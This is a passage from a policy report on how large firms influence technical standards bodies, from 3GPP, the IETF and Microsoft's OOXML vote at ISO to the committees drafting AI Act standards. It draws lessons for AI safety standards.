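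Most contributions never reach a vote. Members submitted about 300,000 between 2005 and 2013. Working groups approved 27% of them, sent 24% back for revision, and never got to 15%, usually for lack of time. Only 7% were rejected or withdrawn. The chair decides which documents a meeting will discuss, so control of the agenda may matter more than votes.

Nine of the 492 firms that attended meetings submitted 60% of the contributions, and a third of the firms submitted none. The number of contributions is only a rough measure of influence, because a small correction counts the same as a major proposal, and the firms that submit the most may simply know the most. Two of the paper's three authors worked for Qualcomm, which depends heavily on income from patents in mobile standards.

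### Technical merit, participation and patents

A patent is "essential" to a standard if nobody can build a device that follows the standard without infringing the patent. ETSI asks owners to license such patents on fair and reasonable terms, but the patents are still valuable. A study for the European Commission estimated that licence fees came to about 12% of the wholesale price of a 3G phone, or about 8% for a manufacturer with good patents of its own to trade. A company therefore has a reason to steer a committee towards a design it has patented, even if another design would work as well.

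Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011), in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*, tested whether large firms influence what a standard says. They studied W-CDMA, the most successful 3G standard, and compared 752 US patents that their owners had declared essential with about 9,600 others from the same technical fields and years. They measured a patent's technical merit by how often later patents cited it, adjusting for its age, and its owner's participation by how many 3GPP work items (pieces of new work) the owner had formally supported. A second set of tests measured participation by the owner's voting weight at ETSI instead.

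Both merit and participation mattered, but participation mattered more. In the model with the most controls, an increase of one standard deviation in citations raised the odds that a patent was declared essential by about 34%, while the same increase in work items raised the odds by about 76%. In models with fewer controls, the increase for work items was up to 150%. The results for voting weight were similar.

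Bekkers and colleagues suggest that committee members trade favours. The technical groups are small, and the participants know one another well. An engineer who lets a rival add an unimportant patented feature can expect the same courtesy later.

Qualcomm was an important exception. It was not active in the standards body when the members chose the basic technology, yet it owned 208 of the essential patents, more than any other company. Later patents cited them over three times as often as the average. An outsider's invention can get into a standard if it is good enough. Siemens, by contrast, took part, and its essential patents received fewer citations than average.

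The study has several weaknesses. ETSI does not check whether a declared patent is essential, so the results may partly reflect active companies being better at claiming patents rather than at getting them into the text. Citations are an imperfect measure of merit. A company that invents much of a technology also has good reason to attend the meetings, so participation may partly measure expertise. An unnecessary patent makes a phone more expensive but does not necessarily make it work worse.

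### Alliances outside the committee

A company can also gain influence before a meeting begins. Telecoms firms belong to many industry consortia outside 3GPP, where they discuss technical features and agree on common positions. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, studied whether these connections help firms in the formal committees. Firms in more consortia might simply be more capable, so Leiponen followed the same firms over time and used two events that changed their connections: a merger between consortia and the arrival of Asian companies.

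Firms that took part in consortia contributed more to new 3GPP specifications. The connections they made there also helped them change specifications already under way. In an earlier version of the study, Leiponen found that firms could use change requests to gain further influence once they had become central to the committees' work.

These results cover the early 2000s, and an accepted change is not necessarily biased, since a consortium may help engineers find a better solution before they propose it. But a rule that gives every member an equal hearing does little to help a company that first sees a proposal after five rivals have agreed on it. Leiponen therefore recommends keeping consortia open to everyone, with fees low enough for small firms. The same concern applies to the Frontier Model Forum and SAFA, whose members could bring a formal standards committee a text they had already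 agreed on.

### Bargaining between blocs

The contest over 3G began before 3GPP existed. In 1997 Japan's largest mobile operator, NTT DoCoMo, ordered a test network from Japanese suppliers and also from Ericsson, Nokia, Motorola and Lucent. According to Bekkers and colleagues, DoCoMo included the foreign companies partly to improve the chances that other regions would adopt the same technology. Nokia and Ericsson then backed a proposal for nearly the same technology at ETSI, while Alcatel and Siemens, which had no part in the Japanese work, supported a rival. The proposal Nokia and Ericsson backed won in early 1998, in the most controversial decision in ETSI's history.

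A similar dispute broke out over 5G in 2016. Radio interference corrupts some of the data a phone receives, so the transmitter adds extra bits that let the phone detect and repair errors. The method for choosing these bits is called a channel code. Earlier mobile networks had used turbo codes for data, and some companies, including the French operator Orange, wanted to keep an improved version. Qualcomm, Samsung and others preferred low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which the American engineer Robert Gallager had invented in the early 1960s. Huawei favoured polar codes, a much newer invention by the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan.

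In October 2016 the 3GPP working group met in Lisbon and chose LDPC codes for long blocks of data. It left open which codes to use for short blocks and for the control channel, which carries brief instructions such as when a phone may transmit. When the group met in Reno, Nevada, the next month, Huawei and its many supporters, most of them Chinese, wanted polar codes for short data blocks, while the other side wanted LDPC codes for all data. After negotiating late into the night, the two sides settled on LDPC codes for all data and polar codes for the control channel.

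The blocs were not entirely national. The Chinese company Lenovo supported LDPC codes in Lisbon and polar codes in Reno. In 2018 it faced public anger in China for not backing Huawei in Lisbon.

The compromise gave each side something it wanted, but it also made technical sense. LDPC codes suit very fast data transfers, and polar codes work well for short messages. A purely technical committee might have made the same choice, so we cannot tell from the result alone how much the bargaining mattered. The result does show that neither side could impose its preferred code everywhere. The drawback is that 5G phones need decoders for both.

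### Commercial interests slowed the internet's standards

Although IETF participants are individuals, many have employers that care about the outcome, so the IETF may not be better protected from large companies than 3GPP is. The number of such employers grew quickly when the internet became a business in the 1990s.

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) asked how this affected the time the IETF took to agree. He first built a mathematical model in which each firm on a committee sponsors its own design and the designs improve from round to round. In each round, the firm with the best design offers the others concessions in return for their support. If they refuse, the committee meets again.

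For a design of quality *x*, the two conditions for agreement are:

- The other firms accept if π(*x*, 0) + γ*b* ≥ β*V*.
- The sponsor makes the offer if π(*x*, 1) − *kb* ≥ β*V*.

Here π(*x*, 1) is the design's value to its sponsor, and π(*x*, 0) is its value to each of the *k* other firms. The sponsor gives up *b* in concessions to each of these firms, but each firm gains only γ*b*, where γ is between 0 and 1. The last term, β*V*, is the value to a firm of waiting for another round.

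Suppose waiting is worth 5 to each of two firms, and a design is worth 8 to its sponsor and 3 to the other firm. If the sponsor can give up 2 and the other firm gains all of it, the sponsor keeps 6, the other firm gets 5, and they agree. But suppose half the value of any concession is lost, perhaps because it makes the design clumsier. The sponsor must then give up 4 for the other firm to gain 2. That leaves the sponsor with 4, so it prefers to wait. The firms fail to agree even though the unchanged design would give them 11 in total and waiting gives them only 10.

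Simcoe tested the model on IETF documents from 1993 to 2003. He measured commercial interest by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, based on how many of a committee's participants came from the private sector. A document might also be slow because the committee was busy or its editors were overworked. He therefore compared standards with other documents that go through the same publication process but do not carry the IETF's endorsement, so firms have much less reason to fight over them.

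Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time needed to agree on a standard. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, so commercialisation added roughly eight months to a typical standard. Standards proposed by academics and non-profits took three to six months longer than those proposed by companies, perhaps because academics and non-profits had less to offer in return for support.

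Simcoe measured delay and did not test whether the final text favoured any firm. In his model, some delay is useful because the committee may find a better design while it waits, but the delay caused by firms holding out for their own designs is inefficient. The comparison also assumes that commercialisation did not slow standards for another reason, such as by making them more complicated than the unendorsed documents. Still, the finding suggests that consensus rules restrain companies by letting them block one another, and that this takes time.

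Large companies have since become more prominent at the IETF. Weyrauch and Winzen's *Internet fragmentation, political structuring, and organizational concentration in transnational engineering networks* reports that by 2018, six large companies supplied more than 40% of IETF document authors. The figures do not show whether independent engineers would have written different standards.

Size has not guaranteed success elsewhere either. In 2019 Huawei led an attempt to win support for a new internet protocol, "New IP", at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) documents that Huawei was by then becoming the company with the most attendees at 3GPP and the IETF. According to Clingendael, the proposal stalled because it lacked technical detail and met political resistance.

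### Who becomes a chair

A working group's chair controls the agenda and judges consensus, so holding that position might be worth more to a company than several ordinary seats. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, studied whether people become chairs because of who they are or who employs them. They collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF, covering 43,209 people over two decades or more.

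3GPP and the IETF choose chairs differently. At 3GPP, the members of a working group elect the chair by secret ballot to a two-year term, and each candidate needs a letter of support from an employer. The chair and vice-chair normally cannot come from the same region or group of companies. At the IETF, senior volunteers called area directors appoint the chairs. A committee drawn at random from other volunteers selects the area directors.

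The largest companies hold more than their share of chairs at both bodies. Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm had the highest overall attendance. The table gives averages for 2014 to 2017.

| Employer | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading companies | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| Twenty leading companies, including those five | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |

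Employees of large companies also tend to be more experienced, so these shares do not prove favouritism. Baron and Kanevskaia therefore compared each new chair with the other people who had attended in the previous year. Experience and expertise were the strongest predictors of who became chair at both bodies. After accounting for these and for how active each employer was, they found that working for a leading company gave no clear advantage at 3GPP, but employees of the five leading companies still had an advantage at the IETF.

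A company might also hire people whose talent does not appear in attendance records. To account for this, the researchers followed individuals who changed employers. They looked separately at people whose employer changed because of a merger or spin-off, since a company rarely buys another just to get one future chair. Moving to a leading company raised a person's chances of becoming a chair at the IETF but had no consistent effect at 3GPP.

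This is surprising because engineers officially represent their companies at 3GPP but are supposed to act as individuals at the IETF, so one would expect the employer to matter more at 3GPP. One possible explanation is that 3GPP openly accepts that companies have interests and tries to balance them, for example by limiting which companies can hold the top posts together. The IETF has traditionally rejected this kind of balancing. Anyone may volunteer there, but being a chair takes a lot of time, which a large company can afford to pay for.

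The evidence for this difference is inconclusive. In the test based on mergers and spin-offs, the result for the IETF was statistically significant only at the 10% level, but it was much stronger in a broader test of all job changes. The comparison of new chairs with other attendees included only 110 appointments at 3GPP, compared with 585 at the IETF, so it could have missed a modest effect at 3GPP. The two bodies also differ in many other ways. Baron's research centre received money from Qualcomm and Intel.

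The lack of a separate employer effect also does not mean that 3GPP's leadership is diverse. Companies pay for the meetings at which engineers gain experience, so an engineer's employer may affect their chances long before an election. The study examined who became chair but not how chairs used the position.

### How Microsoft's document format became an ISO standard

Several large companies opposed one another in the disputes at 3GPP and the IETF, whereas at ISO a single dominant firm, Microsoft, sought approval for a specification it had already written. The specification, which ran to about 6,000 pages, described Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of Microsoft Office 2007. ISO already had a standard for office documents, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which Google and other competitors supported. Some governments wanted to stop using proprietary formats for public documents, and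 Directions on Microsoft (2007) explained that ISO approval would help Microsoft answer such critics.

Microsoft took the format to Ecma, a European industry standards body, which approved it and then submitted it to ISO and IEC on a fast track. National bodies therefore began with a finished specification instead of writing one together. In the first ballot, which closed on 2 September 2007, OOXML met neither the two-thirds nor the one-quarter threshold described earlier, as Google (2007) noted in welcoming the result. The national bodies also sent 3,500 comments.

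New members joined at both the national and international levels before the vote. In Sweden, several of Microsoft's business partners entered the national process shortly before it decided the country's position. *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) reported allegations of ballot-stuffing, and Sweden abstained because of irregularities. Membership of SC 34, the international committee responsible, more than doubled in about a year. Eleven countries upgraded their status at the last minute, which gave their votes more weight. *Failed Microsoft Diplomacy* (Opinio Juris, 2007) noted that Malta, Azerbaijan and Ivory Coast were among the small states that had signed up suspiciously late.

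After the first defeat, delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 to deal with the comments, which officials had combined into just over 1,000 issues, according to ISO (2008). Five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two and a half minutes for each issue. The delegates discussed the issues that countries considered most important, including accessibility and date formats, and handled most of the rest without discussion. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes.

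This time OOXML passed. *Office Open XML officially approved as international standard* (Mara, 2008) reported that participating countries voted 24 to 8 in favour, or 75%, with nine abstentions. If the abstentions had counted, support would have been only 59%. If three of the 24 had voted no instead, the format would have failed. Ten countries, including the UK and Norway, had switched to yes from a no or an abstention, according to BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval*. Norway's technical committee protested against its country's vote, but annulling that vote would have lowered the result only from 75% to 74%.

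Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. One question was whether countries had seen the final revisions, or had enough time to study them, before they voted (Mackie, *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*, 2008). The heads of ISO and IEC advised against taking the appeals further (document published by Groklaw, 2008). To proceed, an appeal needed support from two-thirds of the members of the two organisations' management boards, and none got it (Linux Pro Magazine, *Microsoft Succeeds*). The boards dismissed all four on 15 August 2008 without explaining their reasons in detail. Soon afterwards, six ISO members publicly questioned whether the organisation was still relevant (InternetNews, *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision*, 2008).

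Several countries that had joined the committee for the OOXML vote did not return ballots on its other work, and some of those ballots failed because too few members took part. *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* describes the committee as grinding to a halt.

The case is evidence that a company can influence a vote among countries without having a vote itself. But the influx does not prove that Microsoft recruited every new member, and not all of them supported it. Malta, Jamaica and Uruguay voted yes in 2008, while Ecuador, another country that had upgraded late, voted no. Microsoft's competitors also had a stake in the outcome, and many of the most detailed accounts came from open-source supporters who opposed the format.

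ISO's rules had some effect on the text, because they forced a second round in which critics could get specific faults corrected. But they did not make Microsoft develop a format jointly with its competitors. The company got international approval for a specification it had largely written itself, although China, India and Canada were among the countries that opposed it.

### What carries over to safety standards

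An AI developer is unlikely to earn patent royalties from a safety standard, but it can save money by keeping an expensive requirement out. Simcoe's model applies to this motive too, since the winner of a dispute may gain by not having to redesign its product. Suppose two developers use different tests for dangerous capabilities, and switching to the other's test would cost either of them $20 million. Each has a reason to argue for its own test, as Qualcomm and Huawei had for their preferred codes. The dispute might delay the standard, but each company would also have an incentive to expose weaknesses in its rival's test.

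That check disappears when all the developers prefer the wording that is cheaper to comply with, as described earlier. Agreement at the IETF was slow partly because companies were checking one another, so quick agreement among AI developers could be a sign that they are not doing so.

Influence on AI safety standards would also be harder to detect. Researchers could study mobile standards because companies declare their essential patents and 3GPP publishes the contributions that companies submit. No comparable database lists the safety tests that a committee considered and left out. To find out whether developers had weakened a standard, outsiders would need the earlier drafts and a record of who proposed each change and the reasons given.

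The OOXML case applies more directly to AI, because filling a committee with new members works whatever the subject of the vote. The main obstacle would be opposition from other members. A single developer that wanted a weak AI standard might face resistance from its rivals, as Microsoft did, but if a group of developers all wanted one, the opposition would have to come from outside that group.

Committee officers can change the effect of a safety standard without changing its text. The US Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the society's boiler safety code. Hydrolevel had developed a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at its main competitor was vice-chair of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He helped draft a question about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the subcommittee's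 chair, who worked for an insurance company, prepared the answer. The answer implied that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe, and the competitor's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying the device.

The Court held the society liable under antitrust law because the two men had acted with its apparent authority. They came from different companies, so a rule like 3GPP's, which bars a chair and vice-chair from the same corporate group, would not have stopped them. An AI standards body would face the same risk if its officers could decide, without consulting the full committee, whether a particular model or test met the standard.

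## Who sits on today's AI standards committees

JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, does not publish who attends its meetings or what they propose, unlike 3GPP. According to the European Commission, the committee's internal platform lists its members and the national body that appointed each of them, but not their employers. A code of conduct also bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent. Outsiders therefore have to rely on other sources to find out how many members work for AI companies.

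### Counting the members of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, relies mainly on LinkedIn. The group searched for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles and added others whom LinkedIn posts clearly described as members. It found a few more through sources such as conference websites, for a total of 143 people.

| Type of employer | People | Share |
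|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

People from companies and consultancies made up 55% of the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it, Amazon had two and Google at least one. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the list.

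*Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), a press release from Corporate Europe Observatory, concludes that "Big Tech is effectively setting its own rules for AI standards". The group campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, which doesn't make its count wrong but may have affected how it presented the figures. It added consultants to the company total because they don't have to disclose their clients, and some of its sources said that large companies pay consultants to speak for them. Without the consultants, companies had well under half of the seats.

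The group could not confirm every person's membership. It saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions JTC 21 online, but a consultant looking for clients probably has more reason to advertise a committee seat than a civil servant does.

The European Commission disputed the count only in part. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it put the number of registered experts at more than 200, but it accepted that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, however, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21 had sent its members in March 2025. The results showed civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" making up more than half of the experts, but the Commission did not report how many people had answered.

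Both results could be right if consultants described themselves as independent. If the 24 consultants were counted outside the industry group, Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would be 38% from companies and 62% from everywhere else. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge) puts the number of participating experts at over 1,000, so either the committee has grown or the way of counting its members has changed. The 143 names from early 2025 are therefore a weak guide to its current make-up.

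### What a head count cannot show

National bodies vote on JTC 21's standards, so a company's position in the national committees may matter more than its seats on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate interests held 56% of the seats on the French AI committee, 50% on the British one and 58% on the Dutch one. Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. Heads of delegation have to present the position their national committee agreed on, so Microsoft did not control the three countries' votes. But heads of delegation usually have time to prepare and a good chance of persuading the committee before it decides.

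A multinational can also join standards committees in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries supported similar views and turned out to have the same line manager. A chair who judged consensus by the number of countries speaking would have overestimated support for those views.

Many committee members do very little. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A well-prepared trade unionist could have more effect on a draft than ten company employees who seldom attend. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in all the working groups.

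A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described earlier, is better evidence of influence because it shows what happened to a standard's text. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, SC 42, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

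Opponents objected that the standard dealt with a company's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. They also objected to ISO's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under that definition, a company selling hiring software could weigh the risk of unfairly rejecting applicants against its own opportunity to profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. JTC 21 then went through it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest.

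The companies therefore did not get the text they reportedly wanted, although the argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some people involved suspected that delay was the purpose but offered no proof. Microsoft had more success with OOXML at ISO, where no public authority could refuse to recognise the result.

### Influence through SC 42

Europe often starts from international standards, so companies can influence a European standard before JTC 21, the European committee, begins work on it. SC 42, the international committee, had 51 participating countries and 26 observers in November 2025, according to Hennessy and Mügge. It had published or was developing 82 AI standards, about 20 of which overlapped with JTC 21's programme.

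SC 42 does not publish a breakdown of its experts by employer, but Corporate Europe Observatory identified some people in senior positions. In early 2025, SC 42's chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led working groups. JTC 21's progress chart listed editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards it was drawing on. Six of the editors worked for companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Editors choose much of the wording under debate, though they can't impose a text that others oppose.

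Public-interest groups find SC 42 harder to enter than JTC 21. EU law guarantees certain consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations a place in JTC 21, though not a vote. At ISO and IEC they have to apply to each committee, and some committees have turned them down. Even if SC 42 admitted them, they would need people to attend twice as many meetings. The European Trade Union Confederation receives on average €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, of which AI is one part.

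### Where the leading developers take part

Older technology firms appear most often in these accounts. Some, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop frontier models, but newer developers rarely appear. Corporate Europe Observatory named nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI on JTC 21. Meta and Google both had people on the British national committee, and at least one Google employee sat on JTC 21, though Corporate Europe Observatory did not specify whether that person worked for Google DeepMind. Its list was incomplete, so it may have missed members from the newer companies.

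Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* Interviewees described OpenAI and several similar companies as largely absent from formal standards work. These companies have no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn the procedures, because their products work without a common standard. They prefer faster organisations, such as the Frontier Model Forum.

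Another reason may be what the European standards cover. JTC 21 is writing requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, which other companies often build on top of a developer's model. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its publisher keeps up to date. The Commission instead pointed developers of those models to a separate code of practice. An OpenAI engineer with a month for this work would probably have had more effect on the rules for OpenAI's models by spending it on the code.

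The newer developers are more visible in the United States. The Department of Commerce listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the members of a consortium that NIST set up in 2024 to help with its guidelines on AI safety. The list does not show how much any of them contributed. xAI's agreement with CAISI covers tests of its models rather than work on a standard.

When these companies stay away, the committees lose the companies' inside knowledge of frontier models. Microsoft and Google can supply some of it, but each has seen only its own unreleased models and may not want to discuss them. The committees also miss the chance to learn, before publishing a draft, whether it would work at a company like Anthropic.

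Anthropic nevertheless uses ISO/IEC 42001, according to Roberts and Ziosi. The newer developers' absence also means that fewer committee members have an interest in weak rules for frontier models, although the older companies have similar interests.

### Should formal bodies standardise the frontier?

Roberts and Ziosi think bodies such as ISO and IEC should standardise settled practice, which they call the "trailing edge", and leave the newest technical methods to others. They interviewed a varied group, including people who write standards, people who use them and people at competing organisations, because standards-makers tend to think their own institution should do the work.

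To keep the subject manageable, Roberts and Ziosi concentrated on bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The interviewees agreed that international standards could help, but described four difficulties:

- Few companies adopt AI standards, partly because there are so many competing documents.
- Committees have to settle disagreements on technical grounds, but fairness involves moral choices and differs between countries. Under the American "four-fifths" rule, for example, an employer that interviews 50% of men should interview at least 40% of women. One interviewee said that it would be illegal to deploy a standard based on this rule in the UK.
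- Taking part requires a lot of time. One person estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.
- ISO standards take 18 to 36 months, and developers may have replaced their models several times by then.

Some interviewees also pointed out that bringing in more people to make a committee more representative can slow it further. Newcomers who could attend only some meetings reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

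Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work. An ISO standard might require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, record the results and have a senior person review them. A government AI safety institute or an industry consortium would specify the tests and update them as models changed. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that writes AI benchmarks, already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committee, but the safety institutes' links to the committee appeared weak.

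This would solve much of the speed problem, but it could leave the most important decisions to the consortium. If the ISO standard required "adequate" testing for biological risks and a group of developers defined "adequate", the developers would in practice decide how strict the standard was. SAFA could end up in that position. The arrangement would be safer if ISO also required whoever wrote the tests to include outsiders and publish their reasons.

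The recommendation is Roberts and Ziosi's own argument, and they do not claim that bias is typical of every AI issue. Countries may disagree less about frontier safety than about fairness, but methods for testing biological and cyberattack risks are also changing quickly, so the argument about speed probably applies at least as strongly to frontier safety.

### How a company framework differs from a standard

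*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards for managing risk. It uses the versions in force in 2025. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that promote AI standards or risk management, so they had a professional interest in aligning the companies' frameworks with the standards.

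The companies' frameworks and risk management standards define unacceptable danger differently. Most of the frameworks use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. For example, a framework might require stronger safeguards once a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Risk management standards instead consider the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. In aviation, for instance, catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

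Suppose a company has two models that fall just short of the biological weapons threshold. It offers one to 100 vetted laboratories and the other to 100 million members of the public. A framework based only on capability would treat them alike. A risk assessment would also include how many people might misuse each model, and could rate the public one unacceptable. Meta's framework accounted for how the company planned to release a model, so developers can combine the two approaches.

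Capability thresholds have the advantage that a company can check them before release. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records, but nobody has comparable data on pandemics caused with the help of AI, so an exact probability would be mostly guesswork. The general ISO standards do not solve this problem either, because they leave each organisation to choose and justify its own criteria. Google and OpenAI could follow the same standard and still accept different levels of risk.

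Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the frameworks' specific tests with the discipline of risk management. They found that the frameworks rarely justified their thresholds or explained how test results translated into real-world risk. But some frameworks provided for incident reporting and outside stress-testing of models, which the general standards mostly left out. A committee without the leading developers could copy these ideas from published frameworks, but it would struggle to find out how well they had worked.

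### How the Commission can steer or replace the work

The European Commission has no vote in JTC 21, but it can influence the result in several ways. Its request to CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act listed ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set deadlines. Once the two organisations accept a request, the Commission cannot formally dictate the technical content.

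The Commission can still watch and advise. By February 2026 it had registered seven officials as observers in JTC 21, who explained the law and looked for problems but did not draft. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found faults in how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Two committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had also intervened when a working group's text conflicted with the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this account cautiously because their interviews were off the record and few people could confirm it.

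The Commission's strongest power is to refuse to publish a finished standard's reference, which denies the standard the presumption of conformity. Even after publication, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. However, refusal becomes more disruptive as a legal deadline approaches. If the Commission rejected a mediocre standard a month before the duties began, companies would have to prove compliance another way.

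The Commission could then write common specifications itself. In February 2026 it was not planning to do so "at this stage", though it would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate. A dozen officials had been occupied with reviewing other people's drafts, and writing a full set of replacements would take much more work, so a threat to replace one inadequate standard is more believable than a threat to replace them all.

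EU institutions can also change the rules for standards bodies. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of national bodies may decide on standards that the Commission has requested. The Commission had complained that some multinationals had too many votes at ETSI, the telecoms body whose voting weights depend on revenue. The amendment removed the companies' direct votes on these standards but not their seats on national committees.

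In October 2026 the Commission proposed further changes, including clearer deadlines and rules on when it may use common specifications. It also wants to let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). That might eventually let a specialist AI consortium contribute to European standards, if the Parliament and the member states approve the proposal. The Commission expects the proposal to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, which is still very slow for frontier AI.

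Hennessy and Mügge warn that using these powers more could damage the legitimacy of European standards, which depends partly on the standards bodies' independence. The Commission has been reluctant to control who sits on the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted it to apply to the committees the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude the companies that make AI systems and deprive the committees of their expertise.

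The group also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. A requirement to publish members' employers and consultants' clients would settle much of the argument over the count without excluding anyone's expertise.

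### The European standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. By 21 October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. The others, including those on risk management and cybersecurity, were still in development.

When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, it cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will follow on 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only provided more time.

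The extra time helps companies that want to comply, especially small ones that can't afford to work out the requirements for themselves. But companies that dislike the duties have now seen that a slow committee can delay the law, and consensus procedures give them many opportunities to object. Nobody has shown that a company stalled the work to get the postponement, and the committee had other reasons to be late, including the difficulty of turning fundamental rights into technical requirements.

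## What happens to a standard when a leading firm stays out

The companies whose conduct matters most are also the most likely to stay out of a voluntary AI standard. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and it may also be absent when SAFA begins. Supporters of developer-led standards think a core of willing companies is enough to start with. Those who want public authority behind the standard expect one refusal to lead to others. Who is right depends largely on what a company gains by staying out and whether its absence hurts the remaining members.

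### Forum shopping

A company that dislikes one standards body can often take its work to another or found its own, a practice called forum shopping. Microsoft did this when it took its finished document format to Ecma instead of developing one jointly at ISO. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) explains why some companies can choose a lenient body while others need a strict one.

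In one theory, the owner of a technology wants people to adopt it, but those people cannot fully judge its quality. The owner therefore asks a certifier, such as a standards body, to approve it. A lenient certifier is more likely to approve the technology, but its leniency means that its approval persuades fewer people.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A technology has known benefits *a*, and adopting it costs each user *c*. Its hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A standards body can see the hidden quality and approves the technology only if it is at least *t*. Approved technologies then have an average hidden quality of (*t* + 10)/2, so users adopt an approved technology if:

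*a* + (*t* + 10)/2 ≥ *c*

Suppose adoption costs users 8, so they adopt a technology only if its known benefits and average hidden quality add up to at least 8. A strong technology with known benefits of 4 needs an average hidden quality of only 4. The average is 5 even when a body approves everything, so the owner can choose the most lenient body available. A weaker technology with known benefits of 1 needs an average of 7, which requires a minimum hidden quality of 4 for approval. Its owner has to choose a body that rejects 40% of the technologies it reviews, because approval from a more lenient body would not convince users.

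The weaker owner can also make concessions. If it cuts its licence fee by 1, adoption costs 7, the threshold falls to 2 and the risk of rejection to 20%. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, gives the general result that owners of more attractive standards get friendlier certification and make fewer concessions to users. If there are few certifiers to choose from, the owner may have to concede more than it would like.

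Evidence from real standards bodies fits the theory. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found that bodies friendlier to technology owners required fewer concessions from them. Friendlier bodies also tended to have better standards, which the theory predicts because owners of good technology have less need for a strict body. A company's choice of a lenient body is therefore not a sign that its product is poor. These findings are correlations, though, and Lerner and Tirole were testing their own theory.

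Customers already want models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, so these companies have little need for a strict body's approval. A start-up that hopes to sell to hospitals might need it badly. The theory therefore suggests that leading developers will avoid a demanding standard or found a milder one. Meta's behaviour fits this, since it refused the EU code but signed the White House accord, which Zuckerberg had drafted and which has no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse, so leniency cannot be the whole explanation.

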